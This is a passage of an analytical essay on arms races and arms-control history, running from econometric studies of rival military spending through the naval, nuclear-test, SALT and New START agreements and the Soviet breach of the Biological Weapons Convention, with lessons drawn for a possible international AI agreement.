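Greece and Turkey are both NATO members but have long treated each other as a threat. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some evidence that the two countries' military spending was cointegrated, meaning the two series wander over time but tend not to drift apart permanently. However, the link was not the kind Richardson's equations predict.

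Some researchers have tried to do without those equations. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) treats the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country spends either a high or a low share of its income on arms. It estimates how likely the countries were to move between the four possible combinations. This approach can pick up sudden policy changes that a smooth equation would miss, but it still infers each government's strategy from its spending. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou warn that research on this pair has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to capture. In their view, motives determine whether two simultaneous buildups are an arms race.

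*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) describes the statistical evidence for an arms race between the superpowers as ambiguous and heavily dependent on how researchers set up their equations, even though the Cold War ought to be the easiest case. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) reviews methods for estimating how rivals react to each other's military spending. According to a later account by Smith, that review, like most surveys, found limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations.

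### Neighbours matter more than rivals

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith compared 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, which gave them more data than the few decades of annual figures available for a single pair of rivals. They estimated how a country's military spending, as a share of its national income, changed with the spending of its rivals and of all the countries that affected its security, most of which were neighbours. The estimate for neighbours covers 103 countries because it leaves out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact.

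In the main estimate, if neighbours' military spending doubled, a country's own military spending as a share of national income would be about 9 percent higher, for example almost 3.3 percent instead of 3 percent. If the neighbours were also rivals, this added less than half a percent to the effect, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If fear of an enemy's arms were driving spending, countries should have responded more to rivals. They may instead be copying their neighbours' equipment or worrying about the same regional dangers.

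The average covers large differences between countries. The poorest countries spent more when their rivals did. Rivals' spending had almost no effect on spending in the 33 richest countries, where the Cold War and the crises over Iraq mattered more.

Dunne and his co-authors also estimated a separate reaction for each of 35 countries. Eight had a significant positive reaction and five had a significant negative one. The other 22, including China, had no significant reaction. Chance alone would produce only a few significant results out of 35, so some of these differences are probably real. But each estimate uses at most 16 years of data. Pakistan, which other researchers have found to respond to India, is one of the five with a significant negative reaction.

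### Why reactions are hard to identify

A defence budget depends heavily on the previous one because soldiers must still be paid and half-built ships finished. A ministry may therefore take years to respond to a rival, even one that alarms it. Another government may expect its rival to arm and spend first, in which case its response would appear in the data before the buildup that caused it. Some scholars think rivals have little effect on defence spending. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and attributed arms races to each country's internal politics.

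A shared threat can also raise both rivals' budgets even if neither is reacting to the other. Researchers can try to account for such threats, as Dunne and his co-authors did by marking the years of the Iraq crises, but only if they know about them.

Estimates of how rivals react can depend on the data used. Comparing two countries' budgets requires converting them to one currency, and the choice of exchange rate can affect the result. Budgets also measure what a government spends, not what its forces can do. An earlier version of the study of many countries, which used figures from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found that rivals' spending had a strong effect. When the researchers switched to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and updated the years covered, that effect was no longer significant.

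Even a precise estimate can be hard to interpret. Smith notes that the number Richardson called fatigue could equally measure how quickly a state moves towards the level of arms it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy works. He also warns that researchers can choose among so many measures, periods and equations that they can keep looking until they confirm what they already believed. An explicit policy may be better evidence than a regression. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two combined, which tied its shipbuilding to other countries'.

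### Whether arms races lead to war

Counter-escalation wastes money, but the greater worry is that it could lead to war. In *Arms and Insecurity*, however, Richardson noted that historians mentioned arms races before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) argues that mutual buildups make a dispute more likely to end in war because they change how leaders who think in terms of power politics see it. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) extended the question to minor states, since almost all earlier work had dealt with major powers.

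However, studies that look only at disputes can understate deterrence. Suppose that among 100 pairs of rivals that don't arm, 40 have a military dispute and 8 go to war. Among another 100 pairs that do arm, only 10 have a dispute and 4 go to war. A researcher who looked only at disputes would find that they were twice as likely to become wars when the rivals had armed, at 40 percent rather than 20. Yet arming would have halved the number of wars by preventing most of the disputes.

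In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this problem by identifying arms races independently of whether a dispute followed. Among rivals from 1816 to 1993, they found that arms races made both disputes and war more likely. To check whether underlying hostility could explain the result, they also used a model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. Arms races were still associated with both.

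This evidence counts against the idea that arming usually keeps rivals at peace, but it concerns races in which both sides were already arming, so it doesn't show how often one state's buildup starts a race. Rivals may also arm because they expect a war, and statistical models can't fully account for that expectation.

Military buildups appear less dangerous in data on all military spending than in data on races between rivals. Over a 75-year period, spending increases had no effect on the short-run risk of conflict and were associated with a small, lasting decline in long-run risk. Most of that decline was in internal conflicts with armed groups, so it offers little reassurance about two great powers. The same data link higher spending to more battle deaths when wars happen.

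### Whether treaties change behaviour

If treaties restrain states, they should make some of these races less likely. But comparing states that sign a treaty with those that don't is a poor test of this, because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. One example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and the other 20 intend to build one. Seventy-six of the first group and 4 of the second sign the treaty, and all 20 states that intended to build a bomb do so. Then 5 percent of the signatories build a bomb, compared with 80 percent of the states that stayed out, so the treaty appears very effective even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

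Selection can also hide a real effect. If great powers push hardest for signatures from the states they trust least, signatories may cheat fairly often even though the treaty restrains many of them. A better test would compare signatories with other states that had similar enemies, resources and weapons programmes before the treaty. Even then, states that match on these measures may have had different plans.

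The selection that spoils the test can still help a rival judge a state's intentions. In the example, an observer who knows nothing else about a state thinks it is 20 percent likely to build a bomb, and lowers that estimate to 5 percent once the state signs. So a treaty that restrained nobody could reduce fear, and perhaps make the signatories' later buildups look less threatening. An AI agreement would have this effect only if states that planned to cheat were reluctant to sign it.

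### Why defence budgets reveal little about AI

The purchases most likely to cause alarm after an AI agreement would barely change a state's total defence budget. If a state that spends $300 billion a year on defence doubled its $3 billion budget for offensive cyber forces, the total would rise by 1 percent, and a change in the exchange rate could easily shift the figures more. An itemised document, such as the US budget request for 2027, is more useful, but governments keep many cyber and intelligence programmes secret.

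Spending on protective security may not appear in the defence budget. Companies own many of the data centres that a rival would worry about, and they pay for their own guards and for tighter access to their models. A rival may still count this security as a state buildup.

Spending is also a poor measure of what AI can do. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a state could keep its AI budget flat and still build much more capable systems. Its rival might spend more in response, but a study of budgets would show no increase by the first state that could explain it.

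Richardson's equations may not describe such a competition well. Smith summarises an argument by Brito and Intriligator that the equations break down for military technologies with increasing returns, where each further unit of effort yields more than the last. AI software may be like this, since copying a finished program costs very little. Rivals could then have more than one stable level of arms, and an agreement might move them from a high one to a low one. But a state that had fallen behind in the leading technology would have reason to compete in another. If it responded to its rival's AI programme by buying missiles, a researcher who compared only their AI budgets would find no reaction.

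## What happened after naval and nuclear agreements

After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the naval powers shifted their competition to cruisers, which the treaty left them free to build. Three later agreements between Washington and Moscow also allowed some further arming: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the SALT I agreements of 1972 and the New START treaty of 2010. In all four cases the parties kept arming within the rules. The agreements fared very differently, and the amount of arming doesn't explain why.

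### Cruisers after 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. A table on the history site HistClo lists the permitted battleship tonnage as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A navy could still build any number of cruisers, which were smaller, faster ships that scouted and protected trade, as long as none displaced more than 10,000 tons.

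The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers soon became the minimum in practice too, because a navy that built 7,000-ton cruisers risked meeting 10,000-ton ones. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of these ships, describes this effect as unintentional. Japan began the new race in 1922 by announcing a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the other four powers soon joined in.

Some of their building was not a reaction to Japan. The military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, on the advice of Admiral John Jellicoe, who had toured it in 1919–20. Britain could not afford 70 ships of the largest permitted size, so it pressed for a lower size limit at later conferences. At Washington, the Americans had tried and failed to extend the battleship ratio to other types of ship, so the powers knew they were leaving a gap, but they had not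 agreed on how anyone would use it.

According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought the treaty's limits on both sides would make the American fleet less of a threat to Japanese interests in the Pacific. In the 1920s the worst quarrel over cruisers was between Britain and the United States, which had much less reason to fight each other than Japan and the United States did. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships, but it failed. Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis based on public and private records from both countries, places the low point of British-American relations just after that conference and a compromise between Britain and France had both failed.

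They settled three years later in the London treaty of 1930, which closed much of the gap, though France and Italy stayed outside its new limits. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500, and limited each destroyer to 1,850 tons, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Japan accepted, despite complaining that the Americans wanted a large enough advantage in heavy cruisers to attack. Naval limitation ended in 1936, by which time Japan and Germany had become the main threats.

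Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, still considers the Washington treaty a success because it stopped the battleship race and cut spending on warships, despite extensive Japanese cheating. If that is right, the cruiser race worsened relations while the treaty was keeping naval budgets down.

### Four safeguards for a test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as the debris stays inside the testing country. Banning those tests would have required on-site inspections, which worried the Kremlin, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the problem. The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control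 Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

A week after the signing, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set out their view in a secret paper. The State Department's historians later published it as *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and the United States probably ahead in very small ones. If both sides obeyed the treaty, the Soviets could catch up in small weapons by testing underground, but the Americans could not catch up in large ones. The Chiefs accepted this because the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In return they wanted four safeguards:

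- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

The third safeguard was to prepare openly to leave the treaty, or at least to respond if the Soviet Union left. The Chiefs feared that the Soviet Union might break the treaty suddenly and then run a long series of atmospheric tests. It had done something similar in September 1961, when it ended an informal pause in testing after lengthy preparations. But Senator J. William Fulbright reminded his colleagues, in a debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), that the United States had kept its laboratories working during the pause and tested two weeks later.

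The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would make voters and allies unwilling to pay for defence. The safeguards were therefore partly meant to keep Americans worried, an unusual purpose for a buildup that a foreign observer could easily misread.

Ratification came to depend on the safeguards. According to Medalia's report for Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), the two Senate leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, took the demand for them to President Kennedy, who promised the safeguards in a letter on 10 September. The letter won over Dirksen and with him much of the Senate, which approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

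Moscow had plenty of notice of the American plans. On 1 August, before the signing, Kennedy told reporters that the United States would continue underground testing, according to Real Time 1960s, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs described the safeguards at a Senate hearing on 15 August. The Soviet government likewise stated, in a reply to Chinese critics that Fulbright read to the Senate, that the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from testing underground if need be or from enlarging its nuclear stockpiles. Both governments were assuring their hawks that they could keep building, in statements the other side could hear.

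The published figure for Soviet military spending fell after the safeguards, though one would expect it to rise if they had frightened Moscow. In December 1963, NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet Budget More For Farming, Less For Arms* reported a cut of 600 million roubles for the coming year, to 13,300 million, which lowered the armed forces' share of the budget from 16.1 to 14.6 percent.

The two governments had discussed such restraint during the test-ban talks in July 1963, when Khrushchev suggested freezing military budgets at 1963 levels, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. Kennedy authorised the reply that, if tensions did not increase, he expected to propose a 1964 budget in the same range as the last one, according to Smith's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. In April 1964 President Johnson and Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production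 of bomb material. Together with earlier reductions, the American cuts came to 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for enriched uranium, according to another *Editorial Note*. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev described these cuts and the lower military budgets as steps taken by "mutual example".

The Soviet budget cut may have had little to do with American behaviour, however. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that US officials doubted the cut meant much. In an intelligence paper, the CIA attributed changes in Soviet military policy to economic trouble. Growth had slowed from about 6.5 percent a year in the 1950s to about 4 percent, while defence and space spending had risen by about 40 percent between 1958 and 1963. Even if economic trouble led to the cut, the cut is hard to reconcile with Soviet alarm over the safeguards.

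The treaty caused disputes over whether particular events had broken it. In January 1965 Washington questioned Moscow about a Soviet test, and a week later Moscow questioned Washington about an experiment in which the Americans had deliberately run a reactor until it burned itself up. According to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, remarked that both events may have been accidents. He later quoted the treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" and was not convinced by the American reply. Neither government left the treaty, and neither complained in these exchanges that the other was still testing underground.

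Medalia quotes a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, who told Congress in 1971 that without those underground tests the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground tests routine. This was a poor result for arms control, but it probably made the treaty safer, since a state that can learn what it needs underground has less to gain from a forbidden test in the atmosphere. In the repeated game described earlier, the permitted buildup lowered the temptation to cheat.

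The United States scaled back the third safeguard for the same reason. The safeguard had required readiness to test promptly in the atmosphere, but in 1976 President Ford reduced this to a "basic capability", partly because underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important. In 1993 Congress banned all spending on the safeguard. The treaty is still in force and has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

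Later presidents tried the same bargain with mixed results. In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, with updated safeguards attached. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, despite six safeguards. Opponents thought the government had neglected its earlier promises. They also doubted that it could be sure its weapons worked without testing them, a concern no safeguard could resolve while the ban remained in place.

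### More warheads after SALT I

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Interim Agreement banned new silos for land-based missiles but let each side modernise existing launchers within set dimensions and add submarine missiles if it retired older launchers. It did not limit bombers or warheads.

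The lack of a limit on warheads mattered because of a new technology, the MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. If each side has 100 missiles in silos and one warhead can destroy one silo, an attacker needs all 100 of its missiles to destroy the other side's when each carries one warhead, but only 34 when each carries three, which leaves it with 66. Real attackers would need more warheads because some miss or fail. But MIRVs on both sides still make striking first more attractive, even if neither side builds a new silo.

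American leaders took care to protect their own programmes before they signed. In a recorded conversation published by the Office of the Historian, Nixon asked whether a deal would end ULMS, a planned missile submarine that later became Trident. His adviser Henry Kissinger said it would not, but that they would have a tougher time. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from May of that year, presents the Interim Agreement as interrupting Soviet programmes without affecting MIRVs or ULMS.

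As in 1963, military support came with conditions. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made his support depend on money for Trident, a new bomber and cruise missiles, and told senators that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". According to a National Institute for Public Policy analysis (2022), American negotiators also formally warned Moscow on 9 May that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy and the United States would have to withdraw.

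The Soviet Union also modernised. It was already developing several new land-based missiles that fitted within the limits, and it combined heavy payloads with MIRVs and better accuracy. A Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office records that these missiles were becoming a real threat to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The Nixon administration had wanted the talks to halt Soviet modernisation, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*.

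Some Americans felt that Moscow had taken advantage of their good faith. According to a statement in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the United States had treated SALT as a cooperative process and assumed that the Soviets shared its goal of stability. This is hard to believe because the briefing notes explicitly describe Washington as stopping part of the Soviet effort while continuing its own. Anyone in Moscow who saw the American programmes the same way would have had good reason to continue with Soviet MIRVs. In *Diverting the Arms Race*, Kieninger calls Nixon and Kissinger's MIRV policy a mistake.

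The launcher limits nevertheless lasted beyond the agreement's five-year term. Just after President Reagan abandoned them in 1986, an American participant in the talks told WGBH that the Soviets had not built one new silo since 1972. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002. So SALT I's limits held, and each side responded to the other by adding warheads and improving accuracy.

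### Warheads and missile defence after New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy. Their presidents signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011 (U.S. State Department, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). Each side could choose its own mix of forces within the treaty's limits. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, so a state could put more weapons on its bombers without increasing its official warhead count (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

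Jon Kyl led a group of Senate Republicans who demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising American nuclear forces. In November 2010 the Obama administration offered $85 billion for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* gives the period as 2012 to 2016, but its average of $8.5 billion a year fits ten years rather than five. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December. The yearly budget for this work has since grown to $20 billion. Running and modernising all American nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year, according to a government estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

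Russian officials have objected more to missile defence, which New START left largely unrestricted. Some have suggested that new American defences could affect Russia's willingness to keep the treaty's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, also singles out American missile defence plans, but describes nuclear modernisation as something both countries are doing.

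Missile defences can look more threatening than new warheads because they could stop much of the retaliation left after a first strike. Suppose an American defence could stop 20 Russian warheads. If 200 survived an American attack, Russia could still retaliate with 180, but if only 30 survived, the defence would stop two thirds of them. Russia therefore has to judge the defence together with American offensive forces. It also has to guess how far the defence will grow, which is less certain than the effect of modernising warheads under a fixed cap.

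New START's limits survived a collapse in US-Russian relations. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the United States also promised to respect them, while taking some countermeasures. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the limits for another year without verification. President Trump reacted favourably at first, but a Kremlin aide said the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

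China was a major reason for this. The Russian council estimates that China's arsenal has at least doubled since the mid-2010s, and no treaty limits it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued in the treaty's last weeks that another year of limits would not hinder the American response to China, according to PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Moscow Times (2026) that China would probably speed up its own programme if the United States and Russia deployed more weapons.

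### Whether notice mattered more than size

These cases contain at least six buildups.

| Buildup | Size | What the rival had reason to expect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers after 1922 | Large programmes, while total spending on warships fell | A gap in the treaty, but no agreed number of ships | A serious quarrel in 1927 and new limits in 1930 |
| Underground tests after 1963 | Hundreds of tests | Testing by both sides, which both had announced | The treaty is still in force |
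| US submarines, bombers and cruise missiles after 1972 | Several major programmes | Most of it, since Laird demanded it in public | Launcher limits held until 1986 |
| Soviet MIRVs after 1972 | Several new missile types | Modernisation, but less than occurred | American alarm, though the limits held |
| US warhead modernisation after 2010 | $85 billion promised | Nearly all of it | Little Russian protest, and the caps held to the end |
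| US missile defence after 2010 | Open-ended | Continued work, which Russia never accepted | Russian officials tied the limits to it |

Advance notice was a better guide than size to how much trouble a buildup caused. The rivals took the buildups they had discussed in advance fairly calmly, and objected more to those that went beyond what they had expected. Size was a poor guide, since the most expensive programme in the table drew little protest and the cruiser race caused trouble while warship spending was falling. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an announced and permitted buildup left an observer's estimate of its rival unchanged.

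Russia, however, objected to American missile defence even though it had foreseen that the work would continue, because it had not accepted the buildup and had no limit on how far it might go. In 1963, it seems to have helped that both sides expected the buildup, were able to take part in it, and had said publicly that the treaty allowed it.

Even then, knowing about a buildup in advance did more to preserve the agreement than to limit arming. The Soviet Union knew about American MIRVs in 1972 and built its own. A government that announces a buildup may keep its partner in the treaty but still face more weapons a few years later.

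Sorting the cases this way also risks hindsight bias. The cruiser race could count as foreseen, because the Americans had tried and failed to close the gap at Washington. It would then be a foreseen buildup that caused a serious quarrel, and with so few cases, reclassifying this one would make the pattern much weaker.

### Politics as the common cause

Governments on better terms may spend less on arms aimed at each other, forgive more and keep more of their agreements. If so, relations between the parties would determine both the size of the buildup and whether the agreement survived, and neither the buildup's size nor the notice given would have mattered much.

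Much of the record supports this. Britain and the United States could settle their quarrel over cruisers because neither was planning to fight the other. Limits on the Japanese navy ended once Japan wanted to expand. When the test ban treaty was signed in 1963, both superpowers had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet leaders were falling out with China. Fulbright argued that the Soviet Union kept the treaties that served its interests. He thought it would keep this one because it felt roughly equal to the United States in nuclear technology after its tests of 1961–62 and wanted to spend more on consumer goods. None of these conditions depended on how the Americans carried out their safeguards.

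But two of the agreements lasted longer than one would expect from politics alone. The test ban survived the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. New START's caps survived three years of the United States arming a country at war with Russia. The Russian council suggests one reason was that neither side wanted to look like an opportunist, quietly breaking its promises by adding weapons. Each may also have preferred to keep its rival's weapons capped, however bad relations became.

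Worsening relations between the United States and Russia damaged New START's verification more than its caps. During the 2010 ratification debate, Gottemoeller warned that without the treaty, American knowledge of Russian forces would erode and worst-case analysis would increase. That began well before the caps lapsed, because Russia's suspension of the treaty ended inspections and data exchanges. This would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. Rivals may keep obeying a cap when relations worsen, but without inspections each will find it harder to tell a permitted buildup from preparation for breakout.

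Domestic bargaining also complicates the political explanation. In 1963, 1972 and 2010, the US government agreed to part of the buildup to win generals' or senators' support for the treaty, not because relations were bad. A rival that understands American ratification could see such spending as less hostile. But it would still face the weapons, and some of the people who demanded them did so because they distrusted the rival.

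### Why AI is harder to count

Four chosen cases can't establish a rule. All four are agreements that governments concluded, so they leave out any negotiations that failed because one side feared what the other would build afterwards. The evidence about motives is also uneven. American officials' private arguments are available in detail for 1963 and 1972, but the evidence for Soviet views consists mostly of public statements and diplomatic messages intended for an audience. Soviet leaders could have worried privately about the safeguards and kept quiet because they wanted the treaty.

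AI also differs from battleships and missiles in ways that matter when a government gives notice of a buildup. Diplomats at the Washington and London naval conferences could set a limit of 10,000 or 150,000 tons and expect everyone to know roughly what it meant. Governments could count missile silos in satellite images. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, so other countries have some chance of detecting it. When a government announced a buildup in these terms, its rival had something to check.

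Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, AI differs from nuclear technology in its basis in software, its speed of development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of the works conclude that inspectors would do better to monitor chips than software, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium. But chips don't give off radiation that would help inspectors find them. Nuclear history also has no real parallel to the theft or release of a trained model, which others can then copy.

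In one study in the review, Baker argues that verifying limits on AI could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Others doubt that checks on AI can ever be as reliable as nuclear ones.

Hatz still defends the analogy. She argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold precedents even where its institutions would not work for AI, and that learning why a nuclear solution would fail is useful too. One of her warnings comes from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. By one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI agreement could meet the same suspicion if it froze the weaker side and let the leader continue in other areas, which was presented as an achievement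 in the SALT briefing notes.

The lesson about ratification probably applies best to AI, because it concerns legislatures and armed forces rather than any particular weapon. Senators who demanded new warheads in 2010 could demand new cyber units in return for approving a cap on AI training. The lesson about notice applies less well. If a government announces that it will build two guarded data centres, its rival can look for them, but the rival can't check the size of a cyber force as it could check the tonnage of warships. Agreements on biological weapons and cyber operations may be closer precedents, because they also concern things that are hard to count.

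## What happened after the biological weapons ban and the 2015 cyber pledge

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal business secrets by hacking. Like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, their pledge separated forbidden work from permitted work largely by purpose, which outsiders can't see. A vaccine laboratory may grow the same microbes as a germ weapons laboratory, and a team that hacks into a foreign company for military secrets uses the same tools as one that steals its commercial designs.

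### A ban that Moscow planned to break

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s. Britain had already proposed a treaty banning such weapons, and the United States now supported it. The British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The final treaty, signed on 10 April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but lets them keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes.

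At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the biological weapons ban, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight reserve plants could start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry.

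This buildup breached the treaty, but it was hidden among permitted activities. An interviewee told PBS that the West had no firm evidence of it until 1989. That year, the director of a leading Soviet institute defected to Britain.

### Whether Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating

Many of the people who worked in the Soviet programme believed that the United States had one too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists. All of them had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. But Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, says in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he strongly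 believed the claim until he visited the old American sites in 1991.

Their superiors were better placed to know the truth. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials had access to raw reports showing that the American programme had ended. However, military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped the armed forces win money for new weapons. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme between 1971 and 1992.

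Two men who pushed for the expansion also stood to gain if others believed that the Americans were cheating. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics until 1964. He is credited with saying that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas thinks he probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new germs. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to answer colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

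The United States helped spread this belief. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by mid-year, just before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion.

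Historians' accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that a false belief about the United States may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). According to FAS's summary of the same book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the deception may have reinforced something Moscow already believed. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and programme managers that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He also noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 contain no mention of it.

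These accounts are compatible if the false belief led Moscow to make more anthrax but didn't cause it to cheat in the first place. The papers are weak evidence either way, because the earliest dates from about 15 years after the decision, and the records from 1971 are still closed.

Moscow also had motives that didn't depend on American cheating. Leitenberg says its programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. By 1970 the General Staff was worried about American nuclear superiority and a possible war with China's much larger population. A secret weapon also offered surprise. Alibekov says smallpox became one of the most important Soviet weapons after the world eradicated the disease in 1980, because people were no longer vaccinated against it. This fits the deterrence model, in which a rival's weakness tempts a state to exploit it. Much of the staff seems to have sincerely feared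 American germ weapons, but for the programme's leaders that fear was probably more a useful argument than the main reason.

### Why a visit to an empty laboratory convinced so few

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon thought the buildings were empty because the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

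A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a visit achieves so little. Suppose an observer is 60 percent sure that a rival is cheating. An honest rival would certainly have an empty laboratory, but a cheating rival that had moved its work elsewhere would have one 90 percent of the time. Seeing the empty laboratory lowers the observer's estimate only to 57 percent. If the observer's spies also had an 80 percent chance of finding a secret site and found none, the estimate falls to 21 percent.

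Alibekov reasoned in much the same way in 1991. He saw abandoned buildings and knew that Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest, so he concluded that there was no American programme. But he recalls that the general in charge of the military side threatened to fire his subordinates on the delegation if they found no evidence of one. Alibekov had sincerely believed in the threat and the visit changed his mind, but it could not persuade an organisation that needed the threat to exist.

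### How the West responded to the breach

Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to the other two governments. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks, which ended in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories had still not been opened.

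The United States didn't respond to the Soviet programme by building germ weapons or leaving the treaty. It had little reason to match the programme, since it had decided in 1969 that such weapons weren't militarily useful. The Soviet Union was also collapsing by the time the evidence was firm. The breach did later lead the United States to do defensive research that looked rather like a weapons programme.

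### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

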